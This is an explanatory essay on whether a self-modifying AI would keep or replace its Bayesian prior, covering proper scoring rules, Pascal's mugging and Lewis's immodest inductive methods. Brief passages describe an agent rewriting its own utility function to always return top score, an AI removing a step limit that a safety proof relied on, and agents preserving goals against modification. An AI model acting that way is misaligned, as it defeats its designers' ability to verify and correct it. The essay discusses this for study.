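# Reflective Consistency as a Test for an AI's Priors

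## What is an AI's prior, and what does the test ask of it?

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before it has any evidence. A Bayesian reasoner revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Much of the theory of artificial intelligence models an AI this way, with the designer supplying the prior and the AI updating it on its observations. The rule doesn't determine the prior, so an AI with a bad prior can apply the rule flawlessly and still end up believing false things and acting on them.

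One hope is that an AI capable of reading and changing its own code would repair itself. If its prior were arbitrary or extreme, it might notice this on reflection and replace the prior with a better one. The property at issue is reflective consistency, which an agent has if it would choose to keep reasoning as it does when able to inspect and rewrite itself. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all asked which priors an agent would keep after such an inspection, and the answer depends a good deal on what the agent inspects and what is wrong with the prior.

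### Priors and updating

Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each red or white, and an agent draws them one at a time without putting them back. The agent considers two hypotheses. On the first, the urn holds exactly five of each colour. On the second, someone picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red for every ball, so the urn could hold any mixture. The agent's first three draws are all red.

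The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence. For the even urn that is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1/12. For the urn of unknown mixture it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

The result is the posterior. An agent that began with even odds on the two hypotheses now gives the unknown mixture a probability of 3/4. An agent that began by giving it one chance in a hundred now gives it 1/34, about 3%. This gap matters because the hypotheses lead to opposite predictions about the next ball. If the urn started half red, drawing three reds leaves fewer red balls, and the chance that the fourth is red drops to 2/7. If the mixture is unknown, three reds are evidence that the urn is mostly red, and the chance rises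 to 4/5. Averaging over the two hypotheses, the first agent expects red with probability 67% and the second with probability 30%. Both agents saw the same balls, agreed on the likelihoods and made no mistakes, so the difference comes from their priors.

The urn comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, who used it in *Inductive Bias* to compare an agent that is sure of the even urn with one that is sure of the unknown mixture. Both give the first ball a 50% chance of being red, yet they learn in opposite directions, so 50% cannot be the whole of either agent's prior. Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* describes the whole prior as a table with one probability for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten balls. (On the unknown mixture, the entries that begin red, white, white, red, red sum to 1/60.) The table determines what the agent will predict after any run of draws.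 In this sense, a prior never changes as the agent learns, though the agent's current beliefs do. An AI that replaced its prior would change how it responds to all future evidence, which is a much bigger step than revising a current belief.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the word differently, taking the prior to express the designer's uncertainty about the world and judging the agent against that. It also describes the more common usage, in which the prior is a component that the designer installs in the agent, and concludes that such a prior is part of what is being evaluated. The reflective consistency test concerns this second kind of prior.

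Today's language models contain no such explicit table, but researchers can measure something that plays a similar part. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) elicited the beliefs of several AI agents through 162 pairwise comparisons of propositions per agent in each of three subject areas. With one exception, the agents had stable, strictly ordered beliefs before they analysed any data. In one set of medical tasks, three of the four agents reached an affirmative conclusion when the framing fitted those beliefs and failed to reach it when the framing opposed them. These beliefs already reflect training on a great deal of text, so they are priors only relative to the data in the task. Most arguments about reflective consistency concern an idealised agent that has one prior from the start.

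### What survives a rewrite

An agent can change how it reasons by editing its own code or by building a replacement, and in either case the result is its successor. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent as one that may alter the hypotheses it can represent, its rule for updating, and its rule for accepting further edits. Such edits can change the agent's prior.

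The test for priors requires reflective consistency, which is weaker than reflective stability. To pass, an agent must find no alternative better than its own prior, but it may find some equally good. An agent that is reflectively stable in some respect builds only successors that think as it does in that respect. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent content with any outcome that is good enough. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may equally approve of building a maximizer, which it expects to produce outcomes that are also good enough, so it is not reflectively stable.

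A goal is the standard example of something that survives the test. Someone offers Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill. He foresees that he would murder people if he took it, judges that future by his current values, and refuses. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same argument to an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI avoids becoming a version of itself with other aims because that version would make fewer paperclips. The entry adds that the agent needs to understand how its code relates to what happens in the world, and needs enough skill to edit itself without breaking anything. An agent without that skill might lose goals it wants to keep.

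The argument depends on the agent judging the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function (the function that scores outcomes). The paper gives the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the top score. If the agent rates each future by whatever utility function it will have by then, it makes the change and stops caring about chess.

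Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rationality requires goal preservation. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, since by the time the goal goes unmet it is no longer the agent's goal. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue over two days and will lose that aim overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that not pressing it is irrational on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that prevents it. This seems right for any agent that meets the condition of Everitt and colleagues. But if Southan, Ward and Semler's argument works, it does establish that an agent could fail to meet that condition without being irrational.

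If the paperclip-making AI thinks objects fall at half their true speed, its machines will drop wire in the wrong place, its measurements will disagree with its predictions, and updating will shift probability to a better theory. The AI also has a reason to correct the error, since bad predictions mean fewer paperclips. Nobody needs to have planned for this particular error. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, lists trouble with General Relativity, weak poker play and a tendency to crash at pictures of dolphins as flaws that a self-improving AI could likewise be expected to fix as it became more capable. But an AI that wants paperclips tries to keep wanting them, just as Gandhi tries to remain Gandhi, and neither has made an error that more knowledge would reveal.

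A reflectively consistent degree of freedom is a feature of this second kind. It can take several settings, and an agent with any one of them would want to keep that setting. Designers therefore have to get the setting right themselves, because making the agent more intelligent will not correct a wrong one.

A prior is like the belief about gravity in that it concerns how the world is and can be more or less accurate. It is also like the goal because it is part of the standard the agent uses to judge a proposed change, since the agent needs some probabilities to work out whether a different prior would serve it better. Yudkowsky groups priors with goals as stable by default. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents), warns against reading too much into the Gandhi pill example. The example shows that agents resist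 arbitrary changes, but no law of Bayesian reasoning stops an agent from welcoming some changes to its values or probabilities.

### Two readings of the test

The hope is that an AI built to be reflectively consistent will reject an unreasonable prior. Designers also have reasons unrelated to priors for wanting reflective consistency. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives an example in which a designer proves that a program search inside an AI is safe, assuming that the search stops after 100 steps. If more steps give better results, the AI may remove the limit, and the proof will no longer apply. An AI that would not choose to rewrite itself is easier to reason about. If the hope is correct, designers who achieve reflective consistency will also get a reasonable prior.

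For the test to rule out all unreasonable priors, each one must lead the agent that holds it to prefer some other prior. A single bad prior that its holder would choose to keep is a counterexample. The agent must also switch to a reasonable prior, but it picks the replacement using the prior it is about to discard, so it could pick one that is just as bad.

How demanding the test is depends on what "consistent" means. On a narrow reading, the agent uses its prior to estimate how well it would do with each available prior, and its prior passes if no other is expected to do better. A prior that passes is self-endorsing. Yudkowsky defends this kind of circular reasoning in *My Kind of Reflection*, where he accepts using induction to estimate whether induction will keep working. But his comments under *Priors as Mathematical Objects* point out that Bayesian updating guarantees consistency, not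 correctness, just as five maps of a city can agree with each other and still fail to match the city.

On a broader reading, the prior must also fit what the agent believes about itself, including where the prior came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, describes a person who is strongly convinced that fleas sing, then learns that this conviction came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. The conviction may be coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with that discovery.

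Under the reflection principle, an agent's present probability should be a weighted average of the probabilities it may hold later. *Superconditioning* (2024) connects this principle to the conditions for Bayesian updating. The agent that is sure of the unknown mixture satisfies it. That agent gives the second ball a 1/2 chance of being red, and expects to move to 2/3 if the first is red and 1/3 if it is white, which averages to 1/2. If it expected to end up at 2/3 either way, it would have no good reason to still be at 1/2.

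An AI's prior also includes beliefs about its own workings. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski imagines that cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's probabilities. If the robot knows this, it can treat evidence of a hit as a reason to repair the affected beliefs, provided the damage is not too bad.

The broader reading gives a prior more ways to fail, so it should exclude more priors. Its own weakness is that the agent's beliefs about its origin, future and hardware also come from the prior and the evidence, so a prior that is wrong about fleas may also be wrong about the experimenters.

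### Four kinds of unreasonable prior

"Unreasonable" covers several defects, and there is no reason to expect one test to catch them all.

The simplest flaw in a prior is certainty in something false. An agent that is sure the urn holds five red and five white balls gives every other urn a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. If all ten balls are in fact red, then after five draws without replacement the agent is certain that the next ball will be white. When that ball is red too, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero and yields no posterior. By contrast, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, under its conditions, an agent that gives the true theory any probability above zero, however small, will almost surely converge on it as evidence accumulates.

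A prior can meet that condition and still weight the live possibilities badly. The usual example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens to use some unheard-of power to harm 10<sup>30</sup> people if refused. An agent that gives the threat a probability of one in 10<sup>20</sup> and adds up expected harms calculates that refusing would harm ten billion people, so it pays. The stranger can always name a bigger number, and if the agent's probabilities shrink more slowly than the threats grow, it will keep paying. A comment on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* describes how a builder who has never heard of the problem could create such an agent by accident. The
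 builder installs a prior and a utility function that both look sensible, the AI behaves well in training, and the flaw shows only once the AI is powerful. Convergence helps little here, because the agent has to decide before the evidence arrives. Bad weighting can also make an agent learn backwards, like one whose confidence in red falls to 1/5 after three reds because it has seen so many.

In other cases, the problem is how the prior was chosen. Wei Dai, in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, describes a programmer who gives an AI a prior of either 0.6 or 0.4 that a certain coin will land heads, choosing between them by tossing a second, unrelated coin. The AI's confidence in heads therefore has nothing to do with the coin it is about, even though neither number is extreme and either might be close to the truth. Demski, discussing a version of this case, grants that the AI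 breaks no law of probability but still finds something wrong with its position.

The last kind is a prior that treats all observations as independent and so never learns. In *Inductive Bias*, a monkey fills the urn, picking a red ball with probability 1/4 each time regardless of what it picked before. An agent that is certain of this still puts the chance of red at 1/4 after drawing three reds. A prior that gives all 1,024 sequences the same probability doesn't learn either, and its estimate stays at 1/2. This could also be called false certainty, since the agent is certain of a fixed rate. But unlike the agent that was sure of the even urn, it will never see an event it had called impossible, because it gives every sequence some probability. The agent that is certain about the monkey gives ten reds in a row a probability of about one in a million, and if it sees them, it will still expect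 the monkey's next ball to be red with probability 1/4.

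## Why would a Bayesian agent keep the prior it has?

If an agent uses its current prior to rank possible successors by their expected results, none can rank above a successor that keeps that prior and updates it on the evidence. The proof applies to a terrible prior as well as a sensible one.

### Judging successors by what they would do

Suppose the agent that is sure of the even urn and the one that is sure of the unknown mixture will each see one ball and then bet on the colour of the next, winning 1 if right and nothing if wrong. The unknown-mixture agent thinks the second ball will match the first with probability 2/3. It expects a successor with its own prior to bet on a match and win with probability 2/3, and a successor with the even-urn prior to bet on a change of colour and win with probability 1/3. The even-urn agent thinks the colours will differ with probability 5/9, so it expects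 to win 5/9 on average with a successor that shares its prior and 4/9 with one that has the other prior. Both agents would refuse to swap priors because each expects to win less with the other's.

Peter M. Brown proved the general result in 1976, and a blog post, *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), sets out the proof. An agent with probabilities *c* knows that it will learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true and then choose an action. Beforehand, it picks a rule for turning the evidence into new probabilities. Any rule is allowed, so it could switch to a different prior and update that instead.

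Suppose the evidence turns out to be *E*. A successor that kept the present prior has probability *c*(*w* | *E*) for each possible world *w*, and takes the action *a*\* with the highest expected utility. By those probabilities, the action *a*′ that some rival successor would take cannot be better:

$$\sum_{w \in E} c(w \mid E)\,U(a^*, w) \;\ge\; \sum_{w \in E} c(w \mid E)\,U(a', w)$$

For worlds in which *E* is true, *c*(*w* | *E*) is just *c*(*w*)/*c*(*E*), so multiplying both sides by *c*(*E*) turns the posterior back into the prior. The same inequality holds for every other piece of evidence the agent might receive. Adding them all up gives

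$$\sum_{w} c(w)\,U(a^*_w, w) \;\ge\; \sum_{w} c(w)\,U(a'_w, w)$$

where the subscripts mark the actions that the successors would take in world *w*. The left side is what the agent expects today from a successor with its own prior, and the right side is what it expects from the rival.

The inequality allows ties. If the agent's only decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and it carries one whenever it puts the chance of rain above 30%, then a successor that puts the chance at 90% will act the same as one that puts it at 50%. An agent at 90% is reflectively consistent because it has no reason to move to 50%, but it isn't reflectively stable because it has no reason to resist the move either.

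### Judging successors by their accuracy

An agent that doesn't know which decisions lie ahead could compare successors by how accurate they would be. For this it needs a scoring rule, which assigns a loss to each probability once the truth is out. Under squared error, a successor that gives rain probability *x* loses (1 − *x*)² if it rains and *x*² if it doesn't. An agent that now gives rain probability *p* therefore expects a loss of

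$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

The agent cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *p*. So the agent expects to lose least by keeping its current probability, *p*. Under a different rule, absolute error, the loss is 1 − *x* if it rains and *x* if it doesn't. The table gives the expected losses under both rules for an agent that puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and for one that puts it at 0.1.

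| Successor's probability of rain | Squared error, judged by the 0.9 agent | Squared error, judged by the 0.1 agent | Absolute error, judged by the 0.9 agent | Absolute error, judged by the 0.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

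Under squared error, each agent expects a loss of 0.09 from keeping its own probability, 0.25 from moving to the midpoint between them, and 0.73 from adopting the other's. The agents disagree sharply about the weather, but neither calculation shows which of them is mistaken.

Under absolute error, the 0.9 agent expects to lose 0.18 by staying and only 0.10 by becoming certain of rain. Any agent above 0.5 also expects to do best by becoming certain, because its expected loss falls in a straight line as *x* rises to 1. Reflection therefore moves such an agent to a certainty that Bayesian updating can never undo. Reflection can also make an agent incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives the example of three propositions, exactly one of which must be true. An agent that gives each of them 1/3 has a total absolute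 error of 4/3 whichever is true. If it gave all three a probability of zero, its total would be 1.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every agent with coherent probabilities expects its own probabilities to score better than any others. Squared error has this property, but absolute error doesn't. Pérez Carballo, in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, describes the property as a kind of immodesty, a word David Lewis earlier used for whole methods of learning.

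Brown's proof also covers successors that will learn more before anyone scores them, if a strictly proper rule replaces utility. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved this version, which removes the ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states that the plans an agent expects to be most accurate are exactly those that update its present prior by Bayes' rule on any evidence to which it gives a positive probability. The theorem doesn't determine what the successor does after evidence the agent had thought impossible. The agent that is sure of the even urn expects neither loss nor gain from letting its successor adopt a better prior if a sixth red ball appears. It therefore has no reason to add that instruction, though it wouldn't resist a designer who did.

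### Does the scoring rule decide the result in advance?

Strictly proper rules are by definition the ones that make every coherent agent prefer its own probabilities, so choosing such a rule may seem to assume the conclusion. The philosopher James M. Joyce has an argument for choosing one anyway. Suppose an agent learns only that the objective chance of rain is 0.9. The only rational response is to give rain a probability of 0.9. A scoring rule that made the agent rate some other number at least as highly would be defective, because the agent could then rationally move to that number, which contradicts the claim that 0.9 was the only rational response.

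Alan Hájek objects that Joyce's argument works only if every coherent set of probabilities could be the objective chances of some world. It isn't clear that ethical or mathematical claims have chances, or that claims about the chances themselves do, and an AI's prior may well cover all of these. Richard Pettigrew has defended Joyce on this point, but one can also argue for proper rules without relying on chances.

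Suppose someone will offer the agent a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price picked at random between 0 and 1. A successor buys the ticket whenever the price is below its probability of rain. If the agent's own probability is 0.9, it expects an average profit of 0.405 from a successor that stays at 0.9 and 0.325 from a successor at 0.5. The difference, 0.08, is half the difference in expected squared error. Squared error therefore adds up the losses a successor's beliefs would cause over a range of possible bets. Ben Levinstein, building on results by Mark Schervish, used averages over decision problems to characterise a wide class of strictly proper rules. This defence seems better than Joyce's when the agent is an AI, because the AI needs to care only about what its successor does. Absolute error fails by this standard because it favours a successor certain of rain, which would pay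 0.99 for a ticket that the present agent values at 0.90.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the agent uses its present goals to judge every successor and gets no reward for simply holding a particular belief. If the 0.9 agent received a bonus worth 0.2 for moving to 0.5, its expected loss there would drop from 0.25 to 0.05, and it would move.

A related assumption is that the world doesn't react to what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether some proposition is true. If the agent gives the proposition a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.1, the mind-reader makes it true. Otherwise, the mind-reader makes it false if the agent gives it a probability above 0.5, and true if not. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 sum to 0.9, so they are incoherent, but their total squared error is only 0.05. Any coherent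 pair has an error of at least 0.50. An agent that wants accuracy and knows about the mind-reader will therefore abandon its coherent beliefs. Forecasts that influence the events they describe could create milder versions of this problem.

The agent also has to rank successors by expectation, using its own probabilities as the weights. Without weights, it could reject a prior only if some alternative would be more accurate in every possible world. An agent that gives rain and no rain 0.6 each fails this test, because its total squared error is 0.52 whether or not it rains, and giving each 0.5 would reduce that to 0.50. But no coherent prior fails the test under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. The 0.9 agent does better than the 0.1 agent if it rains and worse if it doesn't, so a comparison without weights can't rank them.

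Another option is to ignore the probabilities and choose the prior with the least bad worst case. This would correct extreme priors. The 0.9 and 0.1 agents each risk a loss of 0.81, and each can cap its loss at 0.25 by moving to 0.5. Pettigrew proved that, for a broad class of proper rules, this policy selects the prior that gives every possible state of the world the same probability. An agent with that prior over the 1,024 sequences of draws from the urn never learns anything from the draws. An agent following the policy would also make strange choices elsewhere, such as preferring a sure £2 to a gamble that pays either £1 or £1,000,000.

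The proof also assumes unlimited computation. An agent that cannot work out everything its prior implies may prefer a successor that thinks for longer. Demski warns in *Reflective Bayesianism* against reading too much into the result even when computation is unlimited. An agent should not think that another fully specified set of probabilities is better than its own, but it can think that someone whose beliefs it doesn't know is better informed.

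The proof is compatible with an agent building a successor that uses someone else's probabilities. Suppose an agent that puts rain at 90% trusts a forecaster whose current figure it hasn't seen. It thinks the figure is 98% with probability 5/6 and 50% with probability 1/6, which averages to 90%. It expects the forecaster's figure to have a squared error of about 0.058, compared with 0.09 for its own, so it would build a successor that copies the forecaster. But copying the forecaster is a way of learning from evidence, and the agent does it because its prior treats the forecaster as reliable. An agent whose prior treated the forecaster as a fraud would ignore the same figure.

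### Pascal's mugging as a stable flaw

Yudkowsky argues in a 2016 Arbital entry that priors are consistent under reflection by default, because an agent with a given prior wants to create copies that have the same prior or an updated version of it. He gives vulnerability to Pascal's mugging as an example of a flaw that might therefore survive.

The expected-utility argument explains why the mugging problem could last. Suppose the agent that pays the mugger considers building a successor that ignores such threats. By the agent's present probabilities, each refusal would save only the contents of a wallet and harm ten billion people in expectation, so it would regard the change as a catastrophe. A more intelligent version would make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion. Experience doesn't help much either. An AI that is wrong about gravity sees its wire land in the wrong place,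 but when a mugger turns out to be lying, the agent sees what it expected, because it already thought the threat was almost certainly empty.

Yudkowsky says cautiously that such flaws "might not" fix themselves and that the stability holds only "by default". One reason for caution is that if the possible harms grow without limit, the expected utilities may not converge, and the agent then can't rank its successors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that such features won't correct themselves automatically. He doubted that Pascal's mugging would come up for AI systems built to act as humans would approve, but this is a disagreement about how to design an AI and doesn't challenge the claim about priors.

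### Priors that expect the past to mislead

The even-urn agent expects a colour to become less likely the more often it appears, which is correct for some urns. Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* imagines anti-Laplacian minds, which reason this way about every kind of event. Laplace's rule of succession, which the unknown-mixture agent follows, makes the opposite prediction. These minds are also anti-Occamian, meaning that they consider simpler theories less likely to be true. When asked why they keep using priors that never seem to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

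A prior like this can be coherent. After *R* red balls and *W* white ones are drawn from a very large urn, Laplace's rule gives the next ball a probability of (*R* + 1)/(*R* + *W* + 2) of being red. An anti-Laplacian agent can use (*W* + 1)/(*R* + *W* + 2) instead. After ten red balls in a row, the Laplacian agent gives red a probability of 11/12, while the anti-Laplacian agent gives white 11/12, even though it had favoured white on each of the last nine draws and was wrong every time.

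If each agent now considers switching to the other's method, it expects a squared error of about 0.08 on the next ball from its own method and about 0.77 from the other's. The anti-Laplacian agent's posterior is still a coherent set of probabilities, so the self-endorsement argument applies to it again after every draw, however long the run of failures.

This agent is stuck because it gives no probability at all to Laplace's rule being right. Laplace's rule makes ten reds in a row a 1 in 11 event, while the anti-Laplacian rule makes it roughly a 1 in 40 million event. If the agent had initially given Laplace's rule one chance in a million of being right, Bayes' rule would raise that to about 78% after the ten draws. The agent would become mostly Laplacian by ordinary updating, without rewriting its prior. So a prior that favours the wrong pattern can be harmless in the long run, provided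 it gives the right one enough probability. The agent will keep its prior whether or not it meets that condition.

### What circular support is worth

A person who relies on induction is in a similar position to the anti-Laplacian agent. If asked why they expect the future to resemble the past, they can only say that this expectation has worked so far. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argues that a mind can only examine itself using itself, and that it would do this worse if it refused to use its best reasoning.

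The essay tries to distinguish this from ordinary circular argument with the example of a sheet of paper that has two sentences on it. One says that everything on the paper is true, and the other says that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing explains how the writing would have come to match the real mass of helium, so a match would be a miraculous coincidence. Induction is different because there is a plausible account of how human brains came to use it. Natural selection would have quickly removed animals whose brains expected the opposite of what usually happened.

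Yudkowsky also considers whether most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after settling into a consistent view of themselves. He doesn't deny it, but replies that humans evolved and were not generated at random. If most self-consistent minds could be wrong, an AI's self-consistency does little to show that its prior is accurate, and the support comes mainly from the account of the prior's origin. The evolutionary account itself rests on inductive evidence, which an anti-Laplacian mind would count against it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that no argument can persuade a listener who lacks the means to follow it, such as a rock.

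An agent learns more about its prior when the prior fails the examination than when it passes. According to the essay, people who lose their religion do so while still religious, when they notice by their own standards that their prayers go unanswered. They can find the error because their existing beliefs imply that things should have gone differently. An inductive reasoner could also find an error this way, since it would have to start doubting induction if the future stopped resembling the past. An anti-Laplacian agent, however, treats a record of failure as a reason to keep its prior.

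### An argument about whether priors can be wrong

In a 2010 LessWrong thread, *Rationality quotes*, somebody suggested that every Bayesian believes their own prior is correct. A participant whom others address as Vladimir replied that priors can't be correct or incorrect. On this view, a prior is the way an agent processes claims about the world, and the agent can evaluate it only by comparing it to itself. Vladimir compared a prior to the mass of an electron. Estimates of the mass can be more or less accurate, but it makes no sense to call the mass itself inaccurate.

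Others objected that an agent with a more accurate prior will reach the truth sooner. One pointed out that a blind person cannot recognise a sighted person by sight, but the sighted person still sees better. Vladimir replied that nobody has a God's-eye view from which to compare priors, so everyone has to judge by their own.

Another participant argued that someone can use their prior to inspect that same prior and find an alternative they expect to get better results. The participant said humans have done this, but added that "some priors are too ineffective to notice they are ineffective." Vladimir answered that anyone who has a better prior in mind and tries to act on it already has that better prior, and that the cruder one they compute with is only a tool.

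Vladimir is right about the ideal agent in Brown's proof, which never finds a fully specified alternative that it expects to do better. Humans can find one because their probabilities aren't coherent and they haven't worked out everything that follows from them. But a prior can still be wrong. If the eleventh ball is red too, the anti-Laplacian agent's squared error is 0.84 and the Laplacian agent's is 0.007, no matter who calculates them. A later comment in the thread cites the statisticians Diaconis and Freedman, who showed that in some continuous problems even a prior that gives the truth a non-zero probability can fail to lead the agent to it.

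A blind person can learn that other people see by asking someone to describe a distant object and then walking over to check. The anti-Laplacian agent could test its Laplacian rival in the same way, but as the red balls kept coming, each correct prediction by the rival would make the agent more confident that the rival's next prediction would be wrong.

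## Can a method of learning fail when it grades itself?

An anti-Laplacian agent gives its own method the highest rating, however often the method fails. Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) studied a family of more sensible learning methods and found that nearly all of them fail when used to grade themselves, because an agent using one would expect another to be more accurate. If such an agent had no evidence and kept switching to the method it rated best, it would approach a method that makes it certain, after seeing one red ball, that every ball is red.

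An inductive method, in Lewis's sense, is a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief, such as a prior combined with Bayes' rule. A method can give estimates of any quantity, including its own accuracy and that of other methods. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. A self-endorsing prior is immodest in this sense.

### Why stable trust requires immodesty

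Lewis imagines consumer magazines that rank each other as they rank other products. A reader would already have to know which magazine to trust before using its rankings to choose one. Now suppose *Consumer Bulletin* rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable. Nobody could keep trusting *Consumer Bulletin* completely, because anyone who did should follow its advice and read *Consumer Reports* instead. Likewise, someone who wants accuracy has a reason to drop a method that isn't immodest, and to drop its replacement too if that isn't immodest either. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust.

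But immodesty isn't sufficient. A fortune-teller in one of Lewis's examples says she knows her crystal ball is reliable because she looked into it for the answer and saw "Yes". Her method is immodest because it recommends itself, but it is still worthless. We therefore need other grounds for choosing among immodest methods, and requiring immodesty helps with the choice only if few otherwise adequate methods are immodest.

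### Learning with an imaginary sample

To find out how many do, Lewis turned to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. Each method adds an imaginary sample to the real one. The imaginary sample contains λ things, divided equally among the *k* kinds that the agent is considering. If the real sample has *s* things, of which *s<sub>i</sub>* are of kind *i*, the probability that the next thing is of kind *i* is

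$$\frac{s_i + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}$$

With two colours and λ = 2, the imaginary sample is one red ball and one white ball, which gives Laplace's rule. The larger λ is, the more real evidence it takes to outweigh the imaginary sample, so λ measures how cautiously the agent learns.

| λ | Probability of red after one red ball | Probability of red after ten red balls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
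| 2 | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 55% | 75% |
| Infinite | 50% | 50% |

Both ends of the range are unreasonable. An agent with λ = 0 follows what philosophers call the straight rule and is certain after one ball that the next will match it, while an agent with infinite λ never learns. The anti-Laplacian method isn't in the family, because with any finite λ the agent's estimate moves closer to the observed proportion as the sample grows.

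### Which λ does each λ recommend?

Lewis also took his measure of accuracy from Carnap. Suppose the universe contains *N* things, and kind *i* makes up a proportion *r<sub>i</sub>* of them. For each possible sample of *t* things, the method gives an estimate of each proportion, and the measure averages the squared errors over all the samples. Carnap's approximation for this average, slightly rearranged, is

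$$\frac{t\left(1-\sum_i r_i^2\right) + \lambda^2\left(\sum_i r_i^2 - \frac{1}{k}\right)}{k\,(t+\lambda)^2}$$

The sum of squares measures how uneven the universe is. It equals 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/*k* if all the kinds are equally common. The first part of the numerator is the error from unrepresentative samples. The second is the error from the imaginary sample, which pulls every estimate towards equal proportions. Raising λ reduces the first error but strengthens this pull.

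The best λ is therefore low in an uneven universe and high in an even one. An agent doesn't know which kind of universe it is in, so it has to use its present method's estimate of the sum of squares, written *E*<sub>λ</sub> below. The λ′ that it then expects to be most accurate is

$$\lambda' = \frac{1-E_\lambda\left(\sum_i r_i^2\right)}{E_\lambda\left(\sum_i r_i^2\right)-\frac{1}{k}}$$

The sample size *t* has dropped out, so it doesn't matter which size Lewis chose. With the estimate worked out in full, the equation becomes long, but if the agent has no evidence it reduces to

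$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda(N-1)}{N+\lambda}$$

Suppose there are 16 balls, and the agent starts with Laplace's rule (λ = 2). It expects to be most accurate with λ = 2 × 15/18, or 1.67. If it switches to that value, it then prefers 1.42, and after that 1.22. After ten switches λ is 0.54, and after seeing a single red ball the agent would give the next one an 83% chance of being red. After fifty switches λ is 0.03, and the chance is 99%. The agent keeps preferring a smaller λ because (*N* − 1)/(*N* + λ) is less than 1 for every positive λ, and it would prefer to keep its current value only if λ were 0.

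An agent with infinite λ cannot learn, but it would also change its λ, because it estimates that the best value is 15. Reflecting once would enable it to learn. If it kept reflecting, though, it would move past every reasonable value towards certainty.

The agent gets the same recommendations after drawing one red ball, because a single ball provides no evidence about whether balls tend to match. At λ = 0, the agent is certain that the other 15 are red.

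Lewis proved that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given sample, and that this method is λ = 0 if and only if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing. With a mixed sample the result is more sensible. If the agent has drawn three red balls and one white from the 16, the immodest method has a λ of about 4.2 and gives the next ball a 62% chance of being red. Laplace's rule gives 67%. An agent using Laplace's rule would now want to be more cautious, though before drawing any balls it would have wanted to be less cautious.

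Lewis thought it clearly unreasonable to trust the straight rule after one observation. Yet if only λ-methods are adequate, and adequacy requires immodesty, then an agent with an empty or uniform sample has no adequate method. He noted that this is worse than ordinary scepticism, which holds only that there is no good reason to adopt any particular method. He kept the immodesty requirement and suggested considering methods outside Carnap's family or, as he preferred, changing the measure of accuracy.

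### Where the bad advice comes from

The fault does seem to lie in the measure. Lewis explains that Carnap's approximation uses the method's estimate for the things outside the sample, but the measure compares that estimate with the true proportion in the whole universe, including the sample.

A universe of two balls shows the effect. An agent using Laplace's rule draws one ball, which is red, and gives the other a 2/3 chance of being red. The proportion of red in the pair is therefore 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 5/6. If the measure compares the agent's estimate for the unseen ball with the proportion in the pair, then 2/3 looks too low. A rival with λ = 1/2 would have given the unseen ball a 5/6 chance of being red, so the agent expects that rival to score better. Lewis's equation also yields λ = 1/2, since 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 1/2.

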